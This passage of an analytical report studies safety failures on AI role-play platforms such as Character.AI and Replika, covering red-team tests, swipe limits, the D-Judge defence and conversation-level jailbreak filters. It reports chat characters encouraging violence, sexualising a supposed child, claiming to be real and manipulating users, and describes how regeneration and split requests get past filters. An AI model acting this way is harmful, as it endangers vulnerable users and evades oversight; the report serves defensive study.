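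This holds only if the filter's misses are random, and they may not be. Suppose it misses 10% overall because it catches everything in nine scenes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, where the characters talk in allusions. There m is 100%, so reading more replies doesn't help.

A platform already has the information it needs to count blocked replies. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of replies in an ordinary chat, the chance of five or more blocks in 100 replies, including swipes, is 0.3%. If another user keeps pressing for forbidden replies and the filter blocks 10% of the model's replies, the chance rises to 98%. A rule that pauses a chat for review after five blocks would then pause nearly all chats of the second kind and very few of the first, even though no single block proves that a user is seeking forbidden replies.

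The invented numbers make the rule look better than it would be in practice, because wrong flags tend to cluster. A filter that misjudges one line of a grim war story will probably misjudge the next one too. An innocent writer whose story triggers the filter 10% of the time would look exactly like the persistent user. A reviewer could tell them apart by reading the chat, but that costs money and reduces users' privacy. The count also misses any user whose forbidden replies the filter never catches, which is usually what happens when a request is split into parts.

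Limiting regenerations is the bluntest option. To keep the total risk below R, a service can allow at most

k = log(1 − R) / log(1 − p)

replies. For a p of 1% and a limit of 5% on the risk, that is five replies. Five is few for somebody trying to get a scene right, and the cap does little if a trivially reworded message resets it. Lowering the temperature after a refusal would make the next reply more likely to be another refusal without rationing anything, but it would also make the alternatives more alike, and users regenerate replies to get something different.

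### Spoiling an attacker's feedback with D-Judge

Many automated attacks use a judge's scores as feedback during the conversation. The attacking program revises its message when the score does not rise and stops when the score reaches its maximum. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) tries to defeat these attacks by making the scores unreliable.

The system passes every reply through a small language model trained to reword it so that it keeps its meaning but sounds more harmful to a judge. A separate program checks that the original and reworded replies imply each other. If they don't, the system tries again, up to five times. The attacking program then builds on a reply that achieved nothing, or stops because the judge gave a harmless reply the top score.

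D-Judge cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best ordinary filter in the comparison lowered it only to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues scored the model's original reply at the point where each attack ended, so that the rewording couldn't distort their measurement. Part of the benefit comes from attacks stopping too soon. When the researchers let the strongest attack continue after a top score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without a defence.

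On a role-play platform, the user who swipes through alternative replies usually judges them. The D-Judge defence keeps the meaning of every reply, so a user who wants a forbidden scene can recognise it as easily as before. Gong and colleagues tested the defence only against automated judges. They also expect it to fail against attacks prepared in advance on another model, because those attacks need no feedback from the protected model.

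The rewording also lowered the role-play score on MT-Bench, a general test scored out of 10 by a language model, from 8.90 to 8.20. Some of that drop may not reflect worse replies, since D-Judge is designed to mislead this kind of scorer. The rewording takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 attempts on average, so a 200-token reply would arrive about 1.6 seconds later.

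D-Judge could also interfere with a platform's own filters. In a test on mildly harmful replies, 58% of the rewordings kept the meaning and changed Llama Guard's verdict from safe to unsafe. A platform would therefore have to filter each reply before rewording it. It would also have to keep the original reply as context for later turns, or a conversation-level filter would be checking a chat that sounds worse than it was.

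### Character.AI's limits on swipes

Character.AI began limiting swipes in March 2026, and the evidence suggests the reason was commercial. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a screenshot in which a free user has run out of swipes for the day and the app offers more for Charms, an in-app currency, or unlimited swipes with a c.ai+ subscription. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026), a log of changes to the company's terms, classifies a June rewording of the limit notices as "metering and paywall messaging".

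The size of the limit is uncertain. Users shared a figure of ten a day, which PiunikaWeb could not confirm. RoboRhythms' *Every Change in the Character AI New Update Is a Cost Cut* gives 400, and reports that the company calls the threshold high and expects it to affect very few people. The blog also reports complaints that getting a usable reply now takes ten or more swipes, up from two or three.

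The difference matters for how much the limit improves safety, whatever its purpose. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of failing, ten replies give a 10% chance of at least one failure, and 400 give 98%. The allowance also renews every day, and subscribers have no limit.

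## How often do live role-play platforms break their own rules, and how have they responded?

Researchers measured most of the rates so far by testing models outside any chat service. A test of a live platform also covers the company's filters, its instructions to the model and its users' characters. Such tests of Character.AI have found that harmful replies are common once a user raises a dangerous subject. In one test, 35.7% of all replies were harmful. In another, 83.3% of requests for help with violence received harmful replies. The testers mostly just chatted, without disguising requests or splitting them up.

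The testers chose the subjects, so neither figure measures how often ordinary chats go wrong. They also applied their own definitions of harm, so the figures don't count violations of the platform's own rules. Character.AI's terms forbid "excessively violent" content and the promotion of terrorism, as Futurism noted in March 2026, but a reply can be bad for a depressed user without breaking any written rule.

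### Nine simulated users on Replika and Character.AI

The most detailed of these tests is *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, by two researchers at Seattle University. They created nine simulated users. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder), and the ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages. A second program scored how well each message fitted the user's profile and the scenario, and had Gemini rewrite weak ones up to twice.

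The researchers began with Replika, a companion app that they set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Each simulated user first had 40 exchanges with it about family, work and hobbies, because these apps may treat new and established accounts differently. Each user then went through nine risky scenarios, four written for that user's condition or community and five used for everyone. Altogether, this produced 1,674 message-reply pairs.

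OpenAI's GPT-5 judged each reply together with the scenario and the user's message, and marked 15.2% of replies as harmful. On 250 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 agreed with them 86.8% of the time, an error rate of 13.2%. At that rate, the true share of harmful replies could be anywhere from about 2%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 28%, if every mistake was a harmful reply that GPT-5 missed.

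The researchers then put the same nine users through the same 25 scenarios on Character.AI and collected 1,586 pairs. GPT-5 marked 35.7% of the replies as harmful. If it made mistakes as often as before, the true rate was between about 22% and 49%. Even the lower figure is high, especially since the procedure again included the opening small talk.

All of these replies came from only two characters, though, one boyfriend and one girlfriend. The researchers picked them because they were popular and had no obviously toxic traits. A character's definition can greatly raise or lower the rate of harmful replies, so the result is much better evidence about those two characters than about the millions of others on the site.

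Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies in the study and set a boundary in only 1.4%. All but two of the harmful replies were supportive, and none of the 23 boundary-setting replies was harmful. Character.AI's characters behaved similarly. When a user announced a risky plan and the character responded supportively, GPT-5 judged 60.3% of the replies harmful. It could recognise the harm because it had the user's message and the scenario, which a message-level filter would lack.

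The next table gives some of the results for Replika.

| Subject of the scenario | Simulated users | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme exercise after eating | Eating disorder | 62.5% |
| Drinking to cope with flashbacks | Post-traumatic stress | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual role-play | All | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from other people | Depression | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasies | Incel | 31.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | Depression | 6.2% |
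| Active suicidal thoughts | Depression | 0% |
| Panic over a small mistake | Anxiety | 0% |

Replika did well when depressed users talked openly about suicide or self-harm and badly when they talked about avoiding their friends, as one would expect if its safeguards respond to explicit mentions of danger. But most of the figures for a single condition come from about 32 replies in two conversations, so one bad conversation could explain much of a difference.

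### The CNN test of requests for help with violence

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, tested ten chatbots with accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. They collected more than 700 responses and published the results on 11 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that the tests ran in November and December 2025 and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

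Character.AI's characters helped with requests about target locations and weapons 83.3% of the time, according to a CNN report quoted by Futurism. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, while Meta AI and Perplexity helped in all 18 scenarios. CCDH nevertheless called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because its characters actively encouraged violence. The Indian Express reports seven such cases, and in six of them the character also helped plan an attack.

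Gizmodo found the results alarming but described them as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test used only 18 scenarios. If the 83.3% is counted by scenario, it represents 15 out of 18, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 94%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of violent requests. The test did not measure how many teenagers make such requests.

The testers combined signs of mental distress and talk of past attacks with questions about targets and weapons. Such a chat can be structured like a split request even when the user isn't trying to hide anything, because a question about a building's location may look innocent on its own.

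Character.AI was withdrawing open-ended chat from minors during the same weeks, although adults could still use it. The 83.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a 13-year-old who registered with their real age would encounter there now.

### Characters modelled on real killers

CNN also found several characters on Character.AI modelled on school shooters. In December 2024, Futurism had already reported dozens of characters based on mass killers, some with hundreds of thousands of views, and Character.AI deleted the ones the reporters had asked about. In March 2026, Futurism found many more through simple keyword searches, including 24 on a single account.

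The creators had used the killers' real names and photographs, so the company could have found the characters by searching its own site for a list of names. The limits of message-level filters therefore don't explain this failure. These examples fit earlier research, which found that Character.AI applied its keyword filter for new characters inconsistently. Deleting only the characters that a journalist reports leaves other creators free to publish similar ones.

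Most of these characters were a dark form of fan fiction, often with the killer as a boyfriend or a friend at school. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cautions against treating them as a major cause of real violence, since many people who chat with them may only be curious. The characters' existence shows that the company did not enforce its rules on what users may publish. Neither their existence nor CNN's figure of 83.3% shows how often they gave dangerous replies.

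### Longer and more persistent chats

For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers held open-ended conversations with five therapist characters on Character.AI. Two characters eventually supported the user's wish to come off antidepressants and supplied a plan to do it, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's. The federation concludes that the platform's guardrails weaken as conversations get longer.

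That conclusion is plausible, since gradual attacks work on many models, but two conversations are weak evidence for it. The characters might have given the same advice at the start if asked. To separate the effect of length from chance, testers would need to make the same request many times, early in some chats and late in others.

A test of ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a role-play platform, better measures the effect of persistence. In October 2026, CCDH asked ChatGPT 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 cases with a safe first answer and got a harmful answer in 49 of them, doubling the overall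 failure rate to 82%.

OpenAI objected to the method, and persistence may have a larger or smaller effect on a role-play platform. But the result suggests that the 35.7% on Character.AI may be well below what a determined user could reach. The simulated users there typed messages to two deliberately neutral characters, and didn't write character definitions or edit or regenerate replies.

### Character.AI's protections for teenagers

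In December 2024, after families had begun to sue, Character.AI introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers and stopped them from editing the characters' replies. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published a review of companion chatbots in April 2025. It found that Character.AI's protections for teenagers, and age gates in general, were easy to get round, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. In *AI Companions Decoded*, the nonprofit rated social AI companions as a category "Unacceptable" for minors.

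Later that year, ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American advocacy group, tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children. The most common category of harm was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 instances. Researchers also counted 173 instances of emotional manipulation, including characters insisting they were real people and demanding more of the child's time. The group counted each harmful reply once, regardless of length. Because these are counts rather than rates, they can't be compared with the 35.7% in the study of simulated users.

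*Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026), on the later bankruptcy case, reports 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15, or about one every four and a half minutes. Ryan attributes the test to New York's attorney general, but it may be the ParentsTogether test, because the two used such similar accounts and units of counting. If so, the two reports are not independent evidence. Character.AI disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters and mental health resources.

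In one test chat reported in a bankruptcy filing, a character began a sexual exchange with a tester posing as a 12-year-old. According to Brinsa, Character.AI filtered one message, but the character continued the exchange and tried to move the supposed child to a private chat.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November. This change relies on identifying which users are teenagers, rather than on judging what they and the characters write to each other. The Kentucky Attorney General later complained that the change was not a complete ban, because minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories.

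The tests can't show how well the separate model for teenagers worked. Testers found serious failures after its introduction, but they didn't run the same conversations before and after the change, or on both the teenage and adult models. The model could have substantially reduced harmful replies and still left hundreds for testers to find.

### Whether restrictions drive users elsewhere

Users who dislike a platform's restrictions can move to SillyTavern and a downloaded model, where the only remaining safeguard is the model's refusal training. A stricter filter on one service could therefore increase the number of people who chat without a filter.

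Character.AI seems to have lost users. Lee and Joseph cite a figure of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. By late 2026 the service had about 12 million users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to the states' court filing described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If both figures count users the same way, the service lost about 40% of them in two years.

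Filters may have contributed, but so may other changes. The company ended open-ended chat for minors, limited free swipes and dropped models that users liked. The totals also don't show where people went. Some may have moved to less restricted services or a general assistant, and others may have stopped chatting with characters. Measuring a filter's effect would require following the same users across services before and after the filter changed.

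### Lawsuits and the bankruptcy sale

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first such suit by a state. That month the company also agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's. Pennsylvania has sued the company too, over characters that claimed to be doctors, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

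Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which let it keep operating while it sought a buyer under court supervision. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Ryan instead attributes the decline to the founders' return to Google. Safety failures clearly added to the legal bills, but it is unclear from either explanation how much of the company's losses those failures caused.

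By then the company had preliminary settlements with five families. It was also negotiating with the states over claims that its characters had impersonated medical professionals and exposed children to sexualised and abusive conversations. Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general notified the court of the problems that any sale would have to address. The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) quotes their concerns about the large number of minors on the service and the "serious risks posed by specific features of the product".

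On 2 December the company announced two sales. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would buy the app and the ongoing business for $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million including other benefits, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Both sales still needed a judge's approval. Infobae reported on 4 December that the hearing was set for 7 and 8 December and that the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

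Under the deals, most of the people who have run the platform's safeguards would leave. Disney agreed to hire at least 60 employees, the majority of the workforce, and its licence covers parts of the safety systems, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). The licence isn't exclusive, so the new owner could presumably keep using those systems, but it would need staff who can adjust them when the models or users' behaviour changes.

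The new owner would also receive adult users' chat histories. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of user data, which covered more than 21 million American accounts. Legal Reader reports that the data included internal risk ratings for accounts the company had flagged, so Character.AI seems to have tracked risk by account as well as filtering individual messages. The attorneys general also claim that the company gave potential bidders information about its safety failures that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or its users, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). If they are right, bidders may have better evidence of how often the platform fails than any outside tester has.

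Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. It describes the deal as the sale of a working platform, with the chats included so that people can keep using their accounts. Whether it can keep its promise about minors depends on the accuracy of its age records. More than 2.1 million of the American accounts had a declared age under 18, but teenagers who gave a false age could still be counted as adults unless an age check identified them. The states also complain that the purchase agreement wouldn't require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

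### What the law requires when a user evades a safeguard

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and to have guardrails against sexually explicit material, according to JD Supra's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*.

If the law requires a company to have guardrails, but not to guarantee that no forbidden reply ever appears, the company wouldn't break it merely because one user worked hard to get past a reasonable safeguard. Its position would be weaker if the safeguard failed whenever someone pressed the regenerate button, since the company built the button and can predict that people will use it. A minor's deliberate evasion is also a poor excuse for the company under a law meant to protect minors, who may be the users most likely to test the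 limits. Courts would have to decide how much user effort shifts responsibility away from the operator.

Qazinform reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut will take effect on 1 January 2027, about when Character.AI's new owner expects to take over.

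## Which defences read the whole conversation, and what do they cost?

A conversation-level filter reads each reply together with the character definition and the earlier chat, so it can catch a request split across several messages, which a filter that reads one message at a time would miss. Anthropic's latest filter of this kind uses very little computing power and flags only 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it looks for information about weapons of mass destruction. Filters built for companion chats make many more mistakes, and on a large platform even a small error rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

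### What the filter receives and what it does

A filter for a role-play platform would work in four steps.

1. The service collects the text. The filter needs everything the model reads (the definition, the user's persona, pinned messages and the retained history) plus the candidate reply. Each line should show who wrote it, with a mark on edited messages.
2. The service adds its rules and separates them from the chat, because a user could write text addressed to the filter. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* puts the policy and the conversation between unique markers and tells the judging model to treat everything inside as data.
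3. The filter scores the text. A small classifier returns a probability, while a language model can also explain its verdict. The judging model in that test returns a reason of under 200 characters, separate yes-or-no answers for harmful intent and harmful content, and a confidence from 1 to 5.
4. The service compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result.

A judge in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) gets its input in a similar layout, with the character's instructions, the chat history and the new reply in three labelled parts. It rates the reply's quality on several criteria, including safety, character consistency and plot. A filter needs a separate safety score, because a well-written forbidden scene could get a high overall score.

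The filter should run on every candidate reply, including each swipe, and again after an edit. Screening the character definition when the creator saves it can't replace this, because the chat may later supply the missing part of the request. If the edit marks show that the user wrote a forbidden line into a reply, the service may want to stop the next reply from building on it but not record it as a model failure. The marks are reliable only if the service keeps the history itself or can verify it with a signature.

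After a flag, the service can discard the reply and generate another, have the character decline, pause the chat or send the chat to a human reviewer. These actions should have different thresholds, because wrongly discarding a reply only delays the user by a few seconds, while users whose accounts are wrongly suspended may lose a story they have been writing for months.

### Rereading, summarising and checking during the reply

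The simplest approach is to reread the whole chat at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens, the filter has read

m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens after n turns. For 100 turns of 200 tokens, that is about a million tokens, although the chat itself contains only 20,000. The service can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the filter's earlier calculations, much as Character.AI does for its chat model. A swipe then costs little extra, because only the candidate reply is new. An edit is more expensive, since the service has to redo the calculations for everything after the edited message.

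A running summary keeps the computation needed for each turn roughly constant, but it may omit the detail that matters. If the summary of the mystery chat is "they discussed the suspects", it leaves out the gardener's left hand. A running risk score contains even less, because it records that earlier messages looked slightly risky but not why. Both become outdated when a user changes or deletes an old message, and the filter then judges the old version of the chat unless the service recalculates them.

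A filter can also check a reply while the model is writing it and stop it partway through. The filter still needs the earlier chat, in full or in summary. If the service shows text as it arrives, the user will already have read the beginning of any reply the filter stops.

### Most failures come after the first reply

*CompanionSafe*, published in October 2026, measures how much a check on the opening exchange would miss. It divides 13 categories of harm, from self-harm and hate speech to manipulation, control and infidelity, into 135 behaviours. For each category, GPT-4o wrote 100 user profiles, each with a matching companion and a scenario, for a total of 1,300 settings.

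Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behaviour. Each of the ten models under test played the companion. The companion model received only its character card and the chat, so it wasn't told what the test was looking for. The researchers ran every setting separately at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 390 dialogues.

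| Turns in the dialogue | Unsafe dialogues, average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (among the safest) | Qwen3 32B (least safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

In the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 83.58% of first failures came after turn 1, and 43.56% came after turn 3. A platform that tested only first replies would miss most of them.

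A longer dialogue gives a model more chances to fail, so these figures don't show that the models became steadily less safe. Of the dialogues still safe at each point, about 12% failed during turns 2 and 3, 9% during turns 4 and 5, and 6% during turns 6 and 7. The risk may have fallen because dialogues with the weakest models and the hardest scenarios had already failed.

All the dialogues are synthetic, and the simulated user was unusually persistent. The researchers chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user because it provoked the most failures in a trial, 18.7% compared with 5.1% for GPT-4o mini. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models compare under pressure than of how often they fail with ordinary users.

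### A filter trained on those failures

The researchers used the unsafe dialogues to train a filter called CompanionGuard. A label on a whole dialogue doesn't show where the harm begins, so they found the first harmful reply in each dialogue and made two training examples: one that ended just before that reply, labelled safe, and one that included it, labelled unsafe. Training on these pairs instead of whole dialogues reduced the false positive rate from 45.90% to 27.05%.

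The next table converts the published scores into detection and false positive rates, using the 528 unsafe and 329 safe examples in the test. Except for CompanionGuard, the models received the list of 13 categories but no special training for the task.

| Filter | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
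| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16% | 3% |

CompanionGuard has the best overall accuracy, at 73.51%. It started as a copy of Llama Guard 3, and training it made a large difference, since Llama Guard 3 itself missed five out of six harmful examples.

The false positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary chat, because every safe example comes from a conversation in which the user was pressing for a harmful response and the model was about to comply. The labels also cover only the behaviour that each scenario targeted, so a filter that flagged a different harm would be scored as wrong. This may be one reason why Claude Sonnet 5, which produced the labels when told what to look for, disagreed with them 28% of the time when it wasn't told.

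The published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught 32% of the harmful chats in *CompanionHarm*, a collection of 1,391 real companion chats, and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. Its training on synthetic chats carried over only partly to real ones.

CompanionGuard receives the dialogue but not the character card, so it has to infer from the chat whether the character is meant to be the user's husband, a rival or a stranger. That relationship can determine whether a line counts as infidelity. A role-play platform using CompanionGuard would also have to drop or rewrite some of its categories, since role-play stories are often about a cheating boyfriend.

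### Summaries that keep the order of messages

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads a chat with less computation, without reducing it to one summary. A small language model first summarises each message separately as 768 numbers. A second network then compares these summaries, taking into account their order and who wrote each message, and can also refer back to individual words.

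This design takes less computation because language models compare every token with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Processing 24 messages of 256 tokens as one text takes 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. Processing them separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively little. After an edit, the service would need to summarise only the changed message again and then rerun the second network.

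The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, compared with 78.3% and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. When they replaced the second network with a simple average of the message summaries, the detector caught 75.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the safe conversations. The relations between messages therefore improve detection, though the message summaries alone are enough to catch most jailbreaks.

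The comparison with Claude probably makes the detector look better than it is. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but both sets include generated attacks of the same kinds. They generated about 55% of the test jailbreaks themselves, and AI also wrote about half of the safe conversations.

Role-play would pose further problems. The detector keeps only the 24 most recent messages and cuts each to 256 tokens, so a long definition won't fit and the opening scene is lost after a dozen exchanges. It also leaves out the newest reply, which an output filter would still have to check. About half of the training jailbreaks disguise a request with a persona, a fictional scene or a scholarly purpose, while the safe examples come mostly from chats with general assistants, so the detector may have learned to treat fiction itself as a sign of a jailbreak.

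### Why the gradient signal weakens in dialogue

Adding context can also make detection worse. In their September 2026 study, Sheta and colleagues found that GradSafe was less accurate on Llama 3.1 8B when it read the user's messages together, and that the loss was larger in long conversations. With at least seven user messages, reading them singly gave an AUC of 0.86 and reading them all together gave 0.74. GradSafe's score is a cosine,

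S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g),

where ∇L(x) is the change that training the model to comply with text x would make, and g is the average change for known unsafe requests. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The formula helps explain how harmless text can dilute the signal from a harmful message. Suppose, as a simplification, that one harmful message adds a change of length 1 in the unsafe direction, and each of k innocent messages adds a change of length 1 in its own unrelated direction. The cosine is then 1/√(1 + k), which falls from 1 with no innocent messages to 0.5 with three and 0.25 with fifteen.

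Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern. GradSafe also had little to detect in successful automated attacks, because the users' messages were neutral and formal. The harmful text appeared in the model's replies, which this version of GradSafe doesn't read, so it would miss anything a user added by editing a reply.

The researchers tried three fixes: subtracting the effect of the earlier context, removing directions typical of harmless chat, and building the unsafe average from multi-turn attacks. All three made detection worse. The first two apparently removed some of the harmful signal along with the harmless part. Hu and colleagues' detector avoids simple averaging by learning which messages to weight more heavily, but it needed nearly 100,000 labelled conversations.

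### Anthropic's cheap first check

Cunningham and colleagues found that a filter reading the input and reply together was harder to get past than separate filters for each. It also used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check the reply as it was written. Anthropic reduced this overhead by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only where needed.

The final system starts with a probe that scores each new token. The probe takes the chat model's activations, which the model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results. It then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

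The researchers faced the same labelling problem as the makers of CompanionGuard. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust that beginning. They therefore weighted each token's contribution to the training loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ),

where the sum covers all the tokens. If three tokens score −3, −2 and 4, the last receives over 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then treat the innocent opening as innocent. In a harmless one, a confident false alarm receives most of the penalty.

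When the probe's score is high enough, a second filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(filter).

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, only about 5.5% reached the second filter. The next table compares this system with the three that came before it.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Ordinary requests flagged | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
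|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One filter that reads the reply with the input | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe first, filter if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

Anthropic had reported that the original version of its separate filters added 23% to the cost of running the model. If that figure also applies to the first row, the final system adds less than 1%. Its vulnerability rate is uncertain because testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

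The 0.05% is the share of requests the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that. But the result depends heavily on the subject. The filter looks for detailed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary users seldom discuss. A role-play filter has to distinguish forbidden scenes from permitted ones that use much the same words.

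The probe also requires access to the model's activations. Character.AI hosts its own models, so it could train a probe. A platform that buys access to another company's model would have to rely on that company or pay for a separate filter.

### Explicit and implicit harm in real Replika chats

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of real companion chats. They collected 43,851 snippets from screenshots that Replika users had posted on Reddit, used six models to find likely harm, and kept 2,123 after human review. Each judge had to choose one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to about 86% for GPT-4o.

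The next table shows how many models had precision below 80%. A model's precision in a category is the share of its labels in that category that were correct.

| Category | Models below 80% precision, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 1 |
| Substance abuse | 2 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 9 |
| Control | 11 |
| Physical aggression | 14 |
| Verbal aggression | 15 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 17 |
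| Manipulation | 20 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models struggle with implicit harm. Manipulation fits that explanation, since a guilt-inducing remark may contain no alarming words. Self-harm fits less well, because it is often explicit but still came second to last. Part of the difference may be due to how common the categories are. Sexual behaviour makes up about 48% of the collection, while manipulation and self-harm are rare, and the same number of false positives lowers precision much more in a rare category.

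CompanionGuard's results give some independent support. On a 0–100 scale combining precision with the share of harm caught, it scored 85 for substance abuse, 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard, which covers dismissing the user's feelings. This conversation-level filter therefore has the most trouble with the harms where its extra context should help most.

The judges also flagged many harmless chats. False positive rates ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9%. Some models flagged physical aggression in a harmless adventure scene where an attacker drags the user's character away. The Qwen model had few false positives, but its overall accuracy was only 53%, so it must have missed or mislabelled more than half of the harmful chats.

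These rates, too, overstate the problem for ordinary traffic. Human reviewers saw only chats that at least four of the six screening models had flagged, so the harmless ones were all chats that several models had wrongly flagged. The definition of harm is also broader than many platforms' rules, since it includes sexual conversations that the user enjoyed.

### Edited replies and rejected alternatives

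None of these studies reports results for edited replies or for alternatives the user rejected. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that the model wrote every reply in the history. The studies differ in how realistic their conversations are and how much text the filter receives.

| Filter or test | Where the conversations came from | What the filter reads |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | AI wrote the training and main test chats; two further tests used real ones | The dialogue up to the latest reply |
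| Hierarchical detector | A mixture of real and AI-written chats | The last 24 messages, without the newest reply |
| GradSafe study | People wrote 537 attacks and AI produced 149; harmless chats were mostly real | The user's messages only |
| Anthropic's probe and filter | Synthetic training data; human attackers and real traffic in the tests | The input and the reply so far |
| *AICompanionBench* | Real screenshots, averaging seven messages | The visible part of the chat |

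An edited reply could help a filter or mislead it. A filter trained on natural conversations might detect the abrupt change in a character's manner, or it might misclassify the user's edit as the model's own misbehaviour. Researchers could measure this by editing replies in an existing test set and scoring each conversation again, with and without labels showing which replies were edited.

A filter that reads only the chosen replies can't distinguish a user who took the first reply each time from one who picked the most extreme of thirty. The service could add to the filter's input the number of times the user swiped for a new reply, or the scores of the rejected replies. This would also let the service respond more selectively than by limiting swipes for everyone.

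### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 conversations (0.1%) break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of them and has a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 950 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only 8.7% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if a share v of conversations breaks the rules, the filter catches a share d of those, and its false positive rate is f, the share of correct flags is

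vd / (vd + (1 − v)f).

The next table keeps v at 0.1%. The last two rows use the test results above.

| Filter | Caught (d) | False positive rate (f) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
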